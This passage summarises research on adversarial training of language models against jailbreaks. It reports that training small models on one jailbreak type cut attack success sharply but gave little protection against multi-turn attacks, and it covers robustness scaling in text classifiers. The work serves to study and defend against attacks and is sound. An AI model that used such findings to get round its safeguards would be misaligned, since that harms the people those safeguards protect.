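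Small language models can also benefit from adversarial training. Wang and colleagues trained three models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters against one type of jailbreak, which lowered average attack success from 58% to 10%. The resistance did not extend to jailbreaks in general, since the training gave almost no protection against attacks spread over several turns of conversation. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), which tested text classifiers such as spam filters, found that larger models need fewer adversarial examples. But each example takes more computation in a larger model, and overall the larger models used their training compute less efficiently.
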